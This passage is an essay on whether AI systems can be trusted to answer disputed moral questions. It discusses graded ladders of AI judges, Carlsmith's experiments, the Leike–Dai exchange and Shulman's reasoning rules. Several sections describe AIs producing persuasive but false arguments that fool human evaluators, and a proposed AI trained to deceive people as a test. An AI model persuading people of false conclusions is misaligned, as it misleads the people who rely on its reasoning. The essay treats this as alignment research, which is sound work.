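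How easily people accept a premise is therefore evidence of its truth only if they tend to accept true premises more readily than false ones. Suppose a reader sees two rival premises, exactly one of which is true. Someone who guesses will pick the true one half the time. A reader who picks it 60% of the time does better than guessing, even without a procedure, and this gap of 10 percentage points is enough to make the fourth step false as a general claim. But if the false premise is more attractive, the reader might pick the true one only 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

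Readers presumably almost always judge clear cases correctly, such as whether people may burn babies for fun. But nobody can measure how accurately they judge the principles that Amara and Tom defend, because there is no agreed answer to check against. So a weaker version of the no-gap argument survives: nobody has shown that people judge disputed moral premises better than chance.

### A ladder of judges

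Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, defends one such hope. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a philosophy writer, and the research organisation Forethought published the essay in July 2026. It puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. One of its proposals relies on the claim that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to tell that Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at Parfit's level. The plan is to build a ladder:

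1. Philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, and try not to reward them for reaching conclusions the philosophers like.
2. Developers use the grades to train an AI that is somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
3. That AI grades the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers do this with several different AIs and trust the answers on which they converge.

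A reader on Forethought's website asked why anyone should believe that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. The example of Parfit supports this belief less than it seems to, because even philosophers who reject his conclusions think he was very good. They are recognising his skill at drawing distinctions, finding counterexamples and deriving surprising results, which they can do without agreeing on which premises are true. Graders who reward this skill may end up with a brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian who still disagree.

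Bentham's Bulldog takes this possibility seriously but doubts that philosophical skill is purely formal. People know things they can't verify and that consistency alone doesn't establish, such as that the universe is billions of years old rather than created five minutes ago with the appearance of age. The essay also counts the falsity of average utilitarianism as something philosophers plausibly know. This is a good example of progress, but philosophers made the case against average utilitarianism by showing that it conflicts with judgements nearly everyone shares, such as those about a world full of tortured people. A ladder could probably produce more results of this kind, but it is harder to see how it would help where no such judgement is available.

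The ladder also depends on each new judge being better than the last. If each had a 90% chance of being better, and these chances were independent, the chance that ten in a row would all be better would be only about 35%. Checking whether the AIs converge would help to catch failures, but less so if they had learnt from the same books and graders, because they could then converge on a shared mistake.

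### What an experiment could test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more cautious in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they mainly look at whether a number has improved, in the ordinary sciences they can use experiments, and in mathematics they can use proofs. *Conceptual research*, which includes philosophy, is research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's theory of relativity took enormous conceptual skill, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test it.

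Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research, because their disagreements about it last so long. But he thinks their judgements still have some value. Analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are new and which objections are forceful, but much less about the answers to the big questions. This fits the difference between judging how skilfully someone argues and judging whether their premises are true.

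He also suggests an experiment in which researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and see whether those people do better with help from AI, for example by listening to two AIs debate the argument. The researchers would know where the mistakes were, so they could mark the answers. This would be a good test of whether AI helps people notice invalid steps, shifts in meaning and omissions. It would be less useful for premises, because researchers can plant a false premise only if they already know it is false, and nobody knows whether the principles about the ventilator are false.

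In another of Carlsmith's examples, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were much cleverer, the same story would be weaker evidence. Readers who are impressed by a long moral argument make a similar assumption, that hardly anyone could make such a good case for a false conclusion. That assumption may be wrong when the author is a very capable AI.

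### Leike and Dai on persuasive arguments

Leike thinks evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, but in an online exchange with Wei Dai he was less optimistic about philosophy. He said evaluation there "is often much harder", and he wasn't sure that it is always easier than production. He found it much easier to imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is persuasive and hard to refute than one making equally persuasive false claims about mathematics or data.

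But Leike doubted that preventing the worst alignment failures would require solving many new philosophical problems. He thought developers would make progress on some of them, including many in decision theory, just by making AI more capable. He also thought questions about which beings matter morally could wait for a while, at least for someone who cares mainly about the long-term future.

Dai answered that even a short list could be a big problem. Putting off the question of which beings matter is itself a moral choice, and it could lead to an atrocity if the long-term view is mistaken. Dai then asked Leike how likely he thought each of three outcomes was: training AIs to do philosophy works well, it clearly fails, or it seems to work while persuasive but wrong arguments fool people. Dai worried about both kinds of failure. People might discover a clear failure only when AIs are already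 at least as good as humans at everything except philosophy. Dai suggested training AIs on all kinds of reasoning in parallel, so that developers would notice early if philosophy was lagging behind, but this would not help if the training only seemed to work.

So Leike and Dai agreed that philosophy is hard to judge, and disagreed mainly about how much of it people will need to judge. In a later interview with Forethought, Dai discussed AI superpersuasion and whether people need to solve *metaphilosophy*, the question of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the future.

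The danger is greatest for disputed premises. Suppose an AI writes a hundred arguments for Amara's principle and a hundred for Tom's, then shows a reader the most persuasive one on each side. The reader's choice may depend more on the writing than on the principles. A second AI could help by looking for flaws in both arguments, because people can usually confirm a specific flaw once someone points it out. But if an argument's only flaw is a false moral premise, the second AI may only be able to offer the opposite premise and another persuasive argument for it.

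### Borrowing methods from questions with answers

Shulman proposes tackling questions that have no answer key with the methods of reasoning that do best on questions that have one. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several extremely capable AIs to reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test them on mathematics, science and forecasting, and put moral questions to whichever did best.

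In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman is more specific about the rules such an AI might follow. It could ask whether it would still accept an argument if it favoured the other side, or commit itself to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Some evidence suggests that rules like these work. Shulman says that when researchers repeat studies from prestigious journals, they may get the original result only about half the time. But studies that a journal agreed to publish before anyone knew the results seem to hold up about as well as they should. Shulman wants the list of rules to be short, so that nobody can hide the desired answers in it. Developers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules can stop it.

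Checking moral arguments would probably catch a lot of bad reasoning. The argument for barring women from professions fails by ordinary standards, and Shulman notes that opponents of women's rights also wrongly predicted that reforms would harm society. Asking people to imagine the sides reversed would expose someone who thinks other people must keep their promises but doesn't apply the same rule to their own.

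Bentham's Bulldog concedes that morality may also require the right starting intuitions, which good reasoning alone might not provide. Suppose two AIs are identical except that one thinks doctors should save the most years of life and the other thinks they should treat whoever came first. They will prove the same theorems and make the same weather forecasts, so they will get the same score on Shulman's test however difficult the questions are, and we can't use the test to choose between them.

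Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is still about as close as people can get to the right answers. A reader on Forethought's website disagreed, arguing that besides looking at test scores, people can ask whether the norms an AI follows in philosophy are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog accepted part of this and suggested adding philosophical questions whose answers people are confident about. That would rule out an AI with monstrous values, but both ventilator AIs would pass, since neither approves of burning babies. The reader also pointed out that people need some view about philosophical method before they can decide which answers to mark as right.

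Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs would have an easier job if moral truths depend on what people would value after ideal reflection, because an AI could verify what people would care about under given conditions. Carlsmith has since suggested that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to some new cases, and that people may still care about having it done in their own way. On views like these, a premise passes the test if people would endorse it after enough careful thought, even if they could never have come up with it. But Amara and Tom might both reflect as carefully as anyone could and still disagree, in which case this test wouldn't show which of their principles to accept either.
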